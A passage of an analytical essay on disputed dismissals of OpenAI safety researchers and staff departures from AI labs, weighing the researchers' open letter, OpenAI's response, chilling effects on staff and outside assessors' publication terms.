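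OpenAI answered that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not publish the evidence. A careful company might well dismiss people for leaking designs, since the designs could end up with a less careful developer, but a careless company might use the same rule to get rid of critics.

Outsiders could decide between these explanations more easily if they knew what the rules were at the time and whether OpenAI had punished people outside the safety teams for similar disclosures. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that OpenAI never asked them about a circulating allegation concerning a memo to the board.

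Their letter describes a mistake that Wang reported. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. Organisations depend on such reports to find faults. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. If Wang's report counted against her, her colleagues will have learned to keep quiet about their own mistakes. OpenAI therefore has a strong interest in making it clear to them if it did not.

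Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang told the remaining staff the message was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Staff who believe her will be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. The rules for outside assessors can also keep what staff say from being published. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

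More than two dozen people still spoke to Axios within two months of the dismissals, so fear had not silenced everyone at the two companies. They may have gone to a journalist because, like nuclear workers who take allegations to the regulator, they had lost confidence in their employer's own process. Unlike a regulator, which can inspect the plant and publish its findings, a journalist usually has to rely on what the sources say.

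### How far the accounts agree

Leike and Robinson did different jobs at OpenAI and left more than two years apart, yet both said that the company put its products ahead of caution. Their agreement matters because Robinson was there for most of the time after Leike left, so the complaint was not only about one team's lost budget. But their accounts are not fully independent. Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recently departed staff and was joining "a parade of former colleagues". People who work on AI safety also often know one another and read the same arguments about catastrophic risk, so ten such resignations are weaker evidence than ten independent reports would be.

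Staff have given much less public detail about decisions inside Anthropic. Sharma's complaint was general. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said he did not want to be part of a race to build self-improving AI, which is an objection to the whole industry. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress safety concerns. If its staff believe that promise, their relative silence is somewhat more reassuring than it would be at a company that had not made one.
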